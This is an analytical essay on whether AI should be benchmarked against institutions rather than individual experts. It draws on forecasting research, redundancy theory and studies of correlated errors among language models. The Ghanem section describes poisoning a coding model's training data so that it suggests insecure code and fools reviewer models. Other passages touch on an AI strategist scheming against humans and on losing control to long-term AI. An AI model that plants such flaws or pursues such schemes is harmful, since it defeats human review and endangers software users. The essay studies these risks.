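# Institutions Rather Than Individual Experts as the Human Benchmark for AI in Adversarial Domains

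## The claim that AI should be compared with institutions

Researchers usually compare artificial intelligence (AI) with individual people. They test a system on the bar exam, against a chess opponent or on a set of forecasting questions, and report how its score compares with a person's. In war, politics, markets and security, there is a case for comparing AI with institutions instead, because people in those fields seldom act outside them. Institutions are lasting arrangements of roles, rules and records through which many people decide and act, such as agencies, firms, courts and markets. Matching the best general, for example, would not show that an AI could match an army.

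The argument for comparing AI with institutions comes from a dispute about whether AI will hit a limit in fields where opponents resist and where good judgement is hard to recognise. These difficulties are separate, though war and diplomacy have both.

### Opponents, and answers that nobody can check

In an adversarial domain, other agents adapt to defeat you. A domain is unverifiable if nobody can quickly and easily check whether a decision was right.

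Cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes, is adversarial because cipher designers study every known attack and build against it. Its results are also easy to check, by testing whether a recovered key decrypts the message. Long-range policy can be hard to check without being adversarial. A government that sets the retirement age for people who are now twenty faces no enemy trying to wreck its pension system, but nobody will know for decades how the choice turned out, and even then nobody will see how a different retirement age would have worked out.

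The psychologist Philip Tetlock traces the trouble to that missing comparison in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A critic who claims that a leader judged badly has to show that the leader misread the situation, that a better option was available, and that proper diligence would have found it. After sixty years and full declassification, it was still unsettled whether Harry Truman was right to drop atomic bombs on Japan, partly because the answer depends on how fast Japan would have surrendered after a demonstration blast. Judging John F. Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis also means accounting for an opponent. Critics on the left think he was lucky to escape a war he had courted, and critics on the right think he conceded too much, but the crisis can't be rerun to test either view.

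Forecasts are easier to assess because a question such as "will this government fall within five years?" eventually gets an answer. Researchers who study political judgement therefore rely heavily on forecasts. A good forecasting score is evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't show whether the same person would choose well when the choice itself changes what happens.

### Claim, reply and rejoinder

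The dispute opens with the claim that AI systems improve fastest where a person or a program can mark their answers. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, explain why in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to a reward. If the reward arrives only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of ending in a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H, which shrinks exponentially as H grows. With p at 5 per cent, a system gets through ten steps about 60 per cent of the time and a hundred steps about 0.6 per cent of the time, which leaves it very little to learn from. A government also cannot replay a crisis the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move. Reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games when Barak and Edelman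 wrote. It has since achieved a great deal in programming and mathematics, where machines can check the answers and where their reasoning would lead one to expect progress first.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is easier to test on some legal tasks than on others. Sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, but preparing a legal filing does not, since reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. Automating filings would also change the profession far more than automating sorting. They add that new knowledge about economic policy or social organisation often requires experiments on people, and societies will not let anyone scale up such experiments at will.

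Opponents make prediction harder. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) point out in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that economies and governments consist of people who try to predict one another and keep adapting to one another's predictions. Their example is an Egyptian in early 2011 who wants to join a protest in Cairo. Going is safe if enough others go, unless a large crowd frightens the government into ordering soldiers to fire, and whether the soldiers obey depends on who they think is winning. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, distrusts current AI forecasts of world affairs for much the same reason, which is that human decisions drive so many of the events. She is giving an expert opinion and reports no test.

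The reply to the claim, however, starts from the fact that nothing about the Cairo example is specific to machines. If rivals who adapt and answers that can't be checked defeat AI, they should defeat human experts too. Tetlock's own project is the standard evidence that they do.

Tetlock began the study in the late 1980s. By his later count, 284 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists took part and made almost 28,000 predictions. Each question offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth falling below 1.75 per cent, landing between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or exceeding 3.25 per cent, and experts spread ten points across them. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, describes the two scores Tetlock computed. Calibration measures whether things that an expert rates at 10 per cent happen about 10 per cent of the time. Discrimination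 measures whether the expert gives high numbers to things that happen and low numbers to things that do not. Someone who always quotes the historical average can be well calibrated but show no discrimination.

The average expert did only slightly better than a strategy that assigned equal probability to each of three outcomes, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. Years of experience and forecasting within one's own field made little difference to accuracy, but style of thinking mattered. The more accurate group, whom Tetlock called foxes, drew on many ideas and doubted all of them, while the less accurate group, the hedgehogs, applied one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, foxes shifted their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory prescribes, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent.

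People often describe these results as worse for the experts than the data show. The experts did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for the untrained public. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that the design made random guessing look too good, because Tetlock had already limited the options to sensible ones and excluded predictions such as growth of a million per cent. Collins accepts this but replies that simple extrapolation is the fairer baseline, and the experts did worse than it.

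Tetlock himself has complained about the exaggeration. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. They used the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057 when predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. When predicting which borders would change, they averaged 0.097 and 0.092 respectively, a negligible difference. The samples were tiny, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country, but specialist knowledge seems to help with some political questions and not with others, even over decades.

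So the reply holds for the average expert on short-range political and economic questions, and more weakly beyond that. It also rests on questions that were eventually resolved, and no tournament can show how well experts choose on questions that never are.

Those who favor comparing AI with institutions accept most of this but object to using individual experts as the benchmark. Gardner and Tetlock concede that the volunteers made their judgements "in isolation" and call this far from the ideal method. By contrast, an intelligence analyst's colleagues challenge the draft, other agencies contribute their own sources, and the official who reads the result can ignore it, ask for more or hedge in case it is wrong.

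An institution can also do well without foreseeing much. Gardner and Tetlock compare the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, which killed 181 people, with a somewhat larger one in Haiti the year before, which killed hundreds of thousands. Neither country knew when an earthquake would come, but New Zealand had designed its buildings for one, though it was also wealthier than Haiti. Forecasters' scores would not have reflected this difference in preparation. The case is better evidence about handling uncertainty than about handling opponents, because an earthquake does not look for weaknesses in building codes.

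### The argument in numbered form

Stated with its premises apart, the rejoinder runs as follows.

1. Humans owe their success in adversarial and unverifiable domains largely to institutions.
2. Scores of individual experts do not capture what institutions contribute.
3. An AI must match or beat institutions in order to succeed in those domains.
4. Therefore an AI's parity with individual experts shows little about whether it will succeed there.

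Premise 1 is a causal claim about history, so it needs a mechanism. The usual candidates are redundancy (several parts can do the same job, so one failure does not stop the whole), checks (one person or body can refuse, delay or reverse another's decision) and error correction (people detect a mistake, limit its damage and change practice so that it recurs less often). A sceptic can offer other explanations for the same successes: money, luck, or opponents who were even worse organised. Institutions are also no better than pundits at some things. Gardner and Tetlock observe that almost all governments, companies and intelligence agencies missed the three largest events of early 2011, which were the Arab uprisings, the Japanese tsunami and the killing of Osama bin Laden. If premise 1 is true, it probably applies more to how institutions absorb surprises than to how well they predict them.

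Premise 2 is nearly true of Tetlock's original experiment by design, because the experiment kept the experts apart. It holds less reliably in general, because an individual's score reflects part of what institutions contribute. A political scientist's forecast, for example, already draws on statistics that a government office collected and reports that a newspaper edited.

The argument relies most on premise 3, and whether that premise is true depends on the job the AI is doing. Its conclusion is only that beating one expert is not enough to show that an AI will succeed. An AI might still match an institution by itself, or many AIs might form one, as *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) recommends.

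### A ladder of human comparisons

Between the lone expert and the institution lie several other things that people call "human performance".

| Human comparison | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | One of Tetlock's 284 forecasters, answering alone | Knowledge and judgement |
| An averaged crowd | The mean of all the hedgehogs' forecasts | Errors in opposite directions cancel |
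| A deliberating team | Four people solving a logic problem together | Members reject one another's mistakes |
| An organisation | A hospital | Specialised roles, and rules and records that outlast the staff |
| A field of competing organisations | Research groups that disagreed about the cause of stomach ulcers | A wrong idea in one place does not end the search elsewhere |

Averaging many people's forecasts greatly improves on a single person's and takes little effort, and the forecasters don't need to know about one another. An aggregate forecast combines many forecasts into one, usually by taking their median or a weighted average. Collins reports that in Tetlock's data, the average fox forecast beat about 70 per cent of the foxes and the average hedgehog forecast beat 95 per cent of the hedgehogs, whose wild errors offset one another. In the long-range study, averages of enough forecasters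 also beat the typical forecaster on both topics, with the largest gains at 25 years.

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a short survey of research on groups, describes a 1932 experiment in which four-person groups solved reasoning puzzles far more often than individuals did. On two puzzles that nobody solved, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them.

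A hospital treats more kinds of illness than any doctor in it can. A research field can also preserve a hypothesis that a single laboratory with one research plan would probably drop, as in the ulcer case that Singer and Garzino Demo describe. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of ulcers, and most researchers settled on excess acid. A few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial hypothesis, which proved right in the 1980s.

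Larger groups and institutions do not always do better than smaller groups or individuals. AI Impacts also cites an experiment with "twenty questions" puzzles in which groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. A commenter on the same page says that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, ending a mistake that many outsiders had recognised for years.

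Disputes about AI often shift between these levels. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, offered a bet that AIs would outperform most trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. The AI side could win by outperforming superforecasters, people whose probability forecasts ranked among the most accurate in large tournaments. It could also win with a lower Brier score than platforms such as Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, or Polymarket, where traders stake money. The terms treat individuals, an averaged crowd and a market as equivalent benchmarks. That may do no harm in a bet about technical progress, but the bet would be useless as a test of the institutional argument, because a win would not show which kind of human performance the AI had passed.

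### Replacement, opponent and member

An AI can do an institution's work, act against an institution, or work inside one. Premise 3 fares differently in each case.

The case for comparing AI with institutions is strongest when AI is meant to replace one. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Customers and investors would compare the firms as a whole. An AI executive that would beat the human one in an interview does not help the all-AI firm if the human firm also has a board that can refuse a reckless plan and auditors who notice missing money. To replace the institution, the AI has to do what the board and auditors do or manage without them.

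A reader who commented on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI strategist needs only one scheme that gives it a significant advantage, whereas its human targets would have to be safe from every scheme. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it requires an attacker to match an institution's overall abilities. But if the institution survives its defeats, the attacker has to win repeatedly, each time against people who have seen the last attack. In both cases, individual skill is a poor guide to the outcome, which depends on where the institution is vulnerable and how quickly it recovers.

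Premise 3 is false for AI as a member. An AI that is about as good as one competent analyst can be worth having on its first day in an agency, because the agency already has people to review its drafts and overrule its advice. Whether the AI matches individual experts is then close to what an employer would want to know. This reasoning applies to what Barak and Edelman call an "AI adviser", but not to what they call an "AI CEO". The adviser recommends a step and explains how it should improve something people can measure, such as market share, and people decide. The chief executive follows a long strategy that has no short explanation and works only if everyone sticks with it, so its users have to follow blindly. They doubt that a sensible board would agree to that. An AI in that position would formally be part of the organisation but would not be subject to the checks that make membership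 safe.

### The nearest published statements

Barak and Edelman come closest to premise 1. They argue that since language developed, individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck on human achievement. Newton, for example, went further than Archimedes because he had more predecessors to build on. They also insist on comparing AI with future humans who have the tools of their time. To lose control to an AI with long-term goals, they say, humans would have to be overpowered despite having the help of "short-term" AI systems, whose products (a piece of code, a bridge design) people can judge on their merits. They expect the long-term AI to have no decisive advantage, because the world is chaotic enough that extra intelligence helps less as plans reach further ahead, much as an elaborate weather model loses its advantage over a simple one after a week or two.

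Their evidence on leadership is weaker. They cite Swedish army entrance tests on which the heads of firms with 250 or more employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if raw information processing decided success in leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the scores show whom Swedish boards and voters pick, and are little evidence of what a far more capable strategist would achieve in the post. Barak and Edelman grant in a footnote that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, though they find this implausible given how much companies already pay.

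Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim that is easier to test. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, "particularly teams of humans", at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that the wording needs care, since it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. They leave military AI, the most adversarial domain, out of their analysis.

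Their reason differs from the institutional one. They think forecasting has a high "irreducible error", the part of the uncertainty that no method can remove, and that people's errors are already close to that minimum. If so, better organisation could barely improve accuracy, for humans or machines. The institutional argument depends on a sizeable gap between what experts manage alone and what they manage together. Tetlock's results fit such a gap better, because experts who lose to simple extrapolation are far from the limit of what anyone could know.

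AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a direct reply, accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It suggests that someone writing in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the ceiling, someone in 2010 individual superforecasters, and someone in 2020 teams of superforecasters without tools. That history is evidence against a fixed ceiling, but weaker evidence against premise 1, since part of the improvement came from organising forecasters better. The prediction itself is now in doubt. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander judged the best AI systems and the best human forecasters too close to tell apart, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) lists the prediction among those already falsified or soon to be.

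Neither essay makes the full argument. Barak and Edelman compare an AI strategist with humans who have tools, but say little about how those humans organise themselves or what lets some groups recover from mistakes that ruin others. Narayanan and Kapoor specify a group, but it is a team rather than an organisation.

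## Redundancy: how fallible members make a reliable group

Redundancy is the simplest mechanism that might explain why an institution outperforms its members. It helps less the more often members fail on the same occasions, whether the group is a committee or a set of AI systems.

### Majorities of independent judges

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. It applies when voters choose between two answers, each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, so that learning one voter is wrong gives no clue about whether another is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) restates his conclusion that the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching certainty.

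If five independent judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right whenever at least three of them are. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5 per cent, because there are ten ways to choose the three. Exactly four are right 41.0 per cent of the time, and all five 32.8 per cent. Before rounding, these add up to 94.2 per cent, which is the chance that the majority is right. A majority of three such judges would be right 89.6 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine 98.0 per cent.

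If each voter is right less than half the time, the same arithmetic makes a larger panel more likely to be wrong. Where answers can't be verified, perhaps nobody knows whether the voters are right more or less than half the time.

Condorcet also took it for granted that someone counts the votes correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He wanted to know how to build a dependable computer when every part sometimes fails, including the parts that check other parts. The obvious design runs three copies of a circuit and feeds their outputs to a component that goes with the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the voting component fails with probability ε, the final output is wrong with probability

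ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If each copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the voting component fails 1 per cent of the time, the output is wrong 3.7 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement, but even perfect copies would leave an error rate of 1 per cent, because the voting component produces the final output.

Von Neumann's solution was to avoid relying on any single component. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and read the bundle as "on" if nearly all its wires were on. After each step of the computation, a restoring stage takes random sets of three wires from the bundle and passes on the majority signal from each set. A bundle with 10 per cent of its wires wrong comes out with about 3.7 per cent wrong, so errors do not accumulate. Provided the parts fail rarely enough and independently, the chance that a whole bundle gives the wrong signal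 approaches zero as wires are added. However, the method needs very large bundles, which ran to thousands of wires in his worked examples.

An organisation has the same difficulty, since its inspectors are as fallible as its clerks. Von Neumann's result shows that correction can work without an infallible person at the top, but it depends on failures being independent, and he did not show that this holds for people.

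### One cause that misleads everyone

Suppose that in 10 per cent of cases all five judges read the same forged document and are fooled by it, but each judge is still right 80 per cent of the time overall. Each must then be right in 88.9 per cent of the other cases (0.8 ÷ 0.9), where the majority is right 98.8 per cent of the time. Because the majority is wrong in every forged case, its overall accuracy is 89.0 per cent, down from 94.2, although each judge is as accurate as before. Adding judges can push the 98.8 towards 100 but cannot help in the forged cases, so no panel of any size can exceed 90 per cent overall.

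The correlation ρ measures how far two judges' errors coincide. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. For two judges with the same error rate e,

ρ = (probability that both are wrong − e²) ÷ (e(1 − e)).

In the forgery example, both judges are wrong in every forged case and in one in 81 of the others, or 11.1 per cent of all cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4 per cent. The correlation between their errors is therefore ρ = (0.111 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16 = 0.44.

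From ρ one can work out how many independent judges a panel is worth. If each of n judges is right with probability p, the variance of their average vote is p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), a formula that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives for panels of AI agents. Independent judges would have only the first factor. The correlated panel therefore has the same variance as a smaller independent one with

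n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

members. This is the effective number of independent members. The five judges in the example are worth 1.8. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, here 2.25, and never passes it.

The effective number describes how much the average vote fluctuates but does not translate directly into accuracy. The five judges with the forgery problem do about as well as three independent judges (89.0 against 89.6 per cent), even though the formula gives them an effective number of 1.8. Panels with the same ρ can differ in accuracy, because accuracy also depends on whether errors affect all members at once or only a few at a time.

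Shared errors make a redundant group less reliable, but they can help when every member has to be right. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives the case of two beliefs that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If a team fails only when both are wrong, as in a redundant group, it fails 4 per cent of the time with independent errors and 20 per cent with fully shared ones. If it fails when either is wrong, it fails 36 per cent of the time with independent errors and 20 per cent with fully shared ones. A rocket launch is an example of the second case, because every department has to have done its own part properly.

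### When an opponent chooses the case

In the forgery example, a forged document turns up by chance in one case in ten. An opponent who knows the forgery works will send it every time, and the panel's accuracy then falls from 89 per cent to zero. Adding members with the same weakness would not help. If the five judges had different weaknesses, the opponent would have to find at least three separate deceptions and use them together. An estimate of reliability based on the correlation in ordinary cases therefore overstates how well a panel will hold up against someone looking for its shared weakness.

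*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same reasoning to software that AI both writes and tests. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder puts a flaw into task x, and t(x) the chance that the tester misses it. The share of tasks in which a flaw gets past both is the average of b times the average of t, plus their covariance, which is positive when the builder and tester tend to fail on the same tasks. If each fails on a tenth of tasks, flaws get through in 1 per cent of tasks when the failures are independent and in 10 per cent when both fail on the same tenth.

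An attacker can also target whatever the builder and tester have in common. Ghanem cites experiments in which a handful of doctored files in a coding model's training data made it more likely to suggest insecure code. An attacker who plants such files in public code can corrupt both the model that writes a program and the model that reviews it. Ghanem hypothesizes that AI builders, defenders and testers all fail together, but nobody has measured all three at once.

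His argument is a problem for institutions that rely on separate organisations for independence. A widely used engineering standard requires an outside reviewer to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, but two companies could meet all three requirements and still license the same model. Ghanem thinks checkers of a different kind can restore some independence. A program that applies fixed rules or a mathematical proof does not share a language model's blind spots, at least for the types of flaw it covers.

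### How redundancy backfires

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) describes three ways extra protection can backfire.

The first is common-cause failure, which Sagan calls common-mode error. Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe* relays two of his examples. Adding two engines to a twin-engine aircraft makes it less likely that all the engines will stop, but doubles the number that could explode and bring it down. Each new guard might be an infiltrator. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being one, the chance of at least one infiltrator is about 10 per cent with ten guards and about 39 per cent with fifty.

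The second, social shirking, is that people make less effort when they know others are covering the same job. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like a fellow student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of those who thought nobody else could hear had sought help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each had an independent 31 per cent chance of helping, at least one would help 84 per cent of the time, which is no better than one person who thinks nobody else can hear. *Redundancy and Reliability*, an economic model that builds on Sagan, shows that the lost effort can outweigh the benefit of extra people and leave the larger team less reliable.

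Overcompensation, finally, means taking greater risks because a backup exists. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals in each joint of its booster rockets. The night before its last launch, in January 1986, the boosters' manufacturer dropped its objection to flying in cold weather, arguing in part that the second seal would hold if the first failed, but the cold had stiffened both seals.

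*Risk Analysis* printed two replies to Sagan's article in the same issue. One of them, Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), treats the problem, as its title suggests, as a question of how many guards to use. That seems the right way to approach the infiltrator example. The first few guards deter many outsiders and the fiftieth deters hardly any more, but the risk of a traitor rises with each guard added, so some number greater than one is best.

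In *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, Carroll (2004) distinguished the logic of the engineers who design a system from the logic of the people who run it. A design rests on assumptions that may not hold on site, and the people there adapt when something surprises them. Unlike von Neumann's wires, a guard might notice that the forger had changed his methods.

Later writers in the same journal disagreed about how serious the problem is. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, complained that an earlier article had overemphasised the pitfalls. He separated failures in which one part damages another, as when an engine explodes, from those in which an outside cause strikes several parts, as the cold did. Placing parts farther apart helps with the first kind of failure, and using parts that differ from one another helps with the second. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in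 *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. Such a simulation can show that extra guards might backfire, but it can't establish how often they do in real systems.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Running many copies of a model, or models from several companies, costs far less than hiring more experts. Redundancy should therefore be one of the easiest parts of an institution to reproduce, if the models' errors differ enough.

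Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a question wrong pick the same wrong answer. For 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60 per cent, against 33 per cent if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it was 42 per cent against 13. Models from the same company or with the same architecture picked the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

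The random baseline is easy to exceed, however, because exam writers include wrong answers that look right, and human candidates would cluster on those too. Kim and colleagues show that the models' errors are correlated, but not that they are more correlated than people's errors.

They also simulated a job market in which twenty employers each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. With random rankings, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, which was the same at every firm. But a capable applicant whom one model underrates is less likely than one might hope to get an interview from another employer.

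Programs written separately can still share mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They had 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language write the program, then ran a million random inputs through each of the 48 versions that passed an entry test. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

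Most of the shared failures came from one geometry problem. The program had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Versions written by different companies' models in different programming languages made this mistake. Other shared failures came from ambiguous written instructions. A badly worded order could likewise cause shared failures in an organisation, however varied the people who receive it.

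### What voting gains

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of the 48 programs and let the majority decide each output. The average fell from 387 failures per million inputs for single programs to 131 for trios. More than half of the 387 came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two sound programs can outvote a bad one. Voting did not remove the shared mistake, so the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

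Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller gain across a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Excluding the weakest solutions, a single program passed every test for a problem 88 per cent of the time, and a majority of five did so 91 per cent of the time. The gain was 44 per cent of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

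The programs' failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. A hostile user would look for inputs like these. The experiment had no opponent, but its result is consistent with the argument about chance and adversaries.

In law, the models often made the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Majority voting still improved on the typical model's score, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the average model scored only about 75 per cent. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent.

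They also point out that for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with similar correlations could raise that figure only to about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time. Errors were almost as correlated between models from different developers as between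 models from the same one.

| Task | Average member | Majority vote | Best single model or program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-interceptor program, failures per million inputs (Ron and colleagues) | 387 | 131 (trios) | 0 |
| Contest programming, problems fully solved (Nogueira and colleagues) | 88% | 91% (five versions) | 98% |
| Colombian law, questions right (Manrique and colleagues) | 75% | 84.3% (15 models) | 90.5% |
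| Relations between sentences, questions right (Kohli) | 68% | 72.0% (nine models) | 71.8% |

In each row the vote beats the average member, but it matches the best member only in Kohli's. On Kohli's two other sets of questions about sentences and short stories, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The results were similar in *SLMJury* (2026), where small models judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61 per cent, and the best single judge scored 89.55.

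These comparisons give the single model one advantage, because the researchers had an answer key and could see afterwards which model was best. Twenty-seven of the 48 interceptor programs never failed, but a buyer without a reference program would not have known which ones. In a domain where answers can't be verified, a panel gives some protection against having chosen a bad model. That protection matters less if the models that rank highest on questions people can mark also rank highest on questions they can't. Manrique and colleagues found that rankings largely carried over from multiple-choice questions to written legal answers, though experts could mark the written answers too.

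A panel can also require more than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. A panel's designer can use this error model to choose how many votes to require when a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection.

### Copies, mixtures and debate

Many copies of one model are the easiest kind of group to assemble, but they gain the least from combining their answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested fifteen models, each in teams of up to thirty copies, on 529 estimation questions with numerical answers, often very large or very small. Averaging can cancel high and low guesses, but it cannot remove an error that every copy shares. For the typical model, such shared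 errors on individual questions made up about 91 per cent of the error variance. By the formula above, thirty copies were worth 1.1 independent estimators. They reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent, whereas unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74 per cent.

Letting the copies discuss their answers made them agree but did not make the answers much better. After three rounds, the spread of answers within teams had fallen by 93 per cent, but the shared error had barely changed. Copies that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's improved about as much. Discussion did not help in *SLMJury* either, where no debating group did better than its strongest member.

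Mixing different models helps more than using copies of one model. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6 per cent less error than those models had in teams of their own copies. On the contest problems, five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given, compared with 24 per cent for five programs from a single model. Neither advantage was large enough for the mixture to beat the best model. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. They used small models with extended reasoning switched off, so newer systems may behave differently.

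Beaumaster and Schrater tested newer models and found a case where a mixture of models did better than copies of the best one. The models read the opening of a game of Hanabi, a card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and give hints. They had to work out which of two hint conventions each player was using. A misreading does little harm if another teammate reads the player correctly, so the main danger is that all three observers are wrong together.

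Among players who had received a hint, the error rate fell from 32 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to 11 per cent with Anthropic's more capable Claude Opus 5.5. But the chance that three copies were all wrong fell only from 16 to 9 per cent. If copies of Opus had erred independently, all three would have been wrong 0.15 per cent of the time. Opus avoided the mistakes that varied from copy to copy but still made most of the ones that every copy made. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus wrote 13 times as much per answer, but it was no more accurate and its copies' errors were no more independent.

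In teams of three different Claude models, all three members were wrong at once 7.5 per cent of the time. This was less often than in the teams of Opus copies, even though the mixed teams' members were individually wrong more often (17 per cent). The difference is small, and a team benefits only if it can act on the one correct reading, which a majority vote would discard. In Hanabi a team can often do this, because one well-informed teammate is enough to save a card.

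The evidence is mixed on whether models will become more alike as they improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs overlapped less in which tests they failed. Kim and colleagues counted identical answers when both models were wrong, whereas Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test, even if the programs' outputs differed. The first study also used multiple-choice questions, which leave fewer ways to be wrong than writing a program does.

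### Human experts are not independent either

Knight and Leveson's programmers worked apart, at two universities, and still failed together. Human groups need the same test as AI ones.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on his three sets of questions, about twice as many as nine AI models are worth. This probably overstates the human advantage, because the answer scored as correct was the one most of 100 annotators had given. If most of them made the same mistake, it was scored as correct, and a model that avoided it would have been marked wrong.

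Beaumaster and Schrater looked at three sets of human judgements with other standards of correctness, from 2,571 people labelling images, 2,442 people judging actors' emotions in video clips, and 6,608 volunteers forecasting world events in the Good Judgment Project tournament. For the images, three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For both the clips and the forecasts, the figure was 2.7 times. As with the AI models, greater accuracy reduced these shared errors by less than independence predicts. Among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, three people were all wrong on 2.95 per cent of questions, compared with the 0.15 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

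That last figure implies that each forecaster was wrong about 11 per cent of the time, which was also Opus's error rate in the card game. Three of the forecasters were all wrong together 3 per cent of the time, while three copies of Opus were all wrong together 9 per cent of the time. Forecasting elections and reading hints in a card game are very different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the view that people's errors are substantially correlated, but less than the errors of copies of one model.

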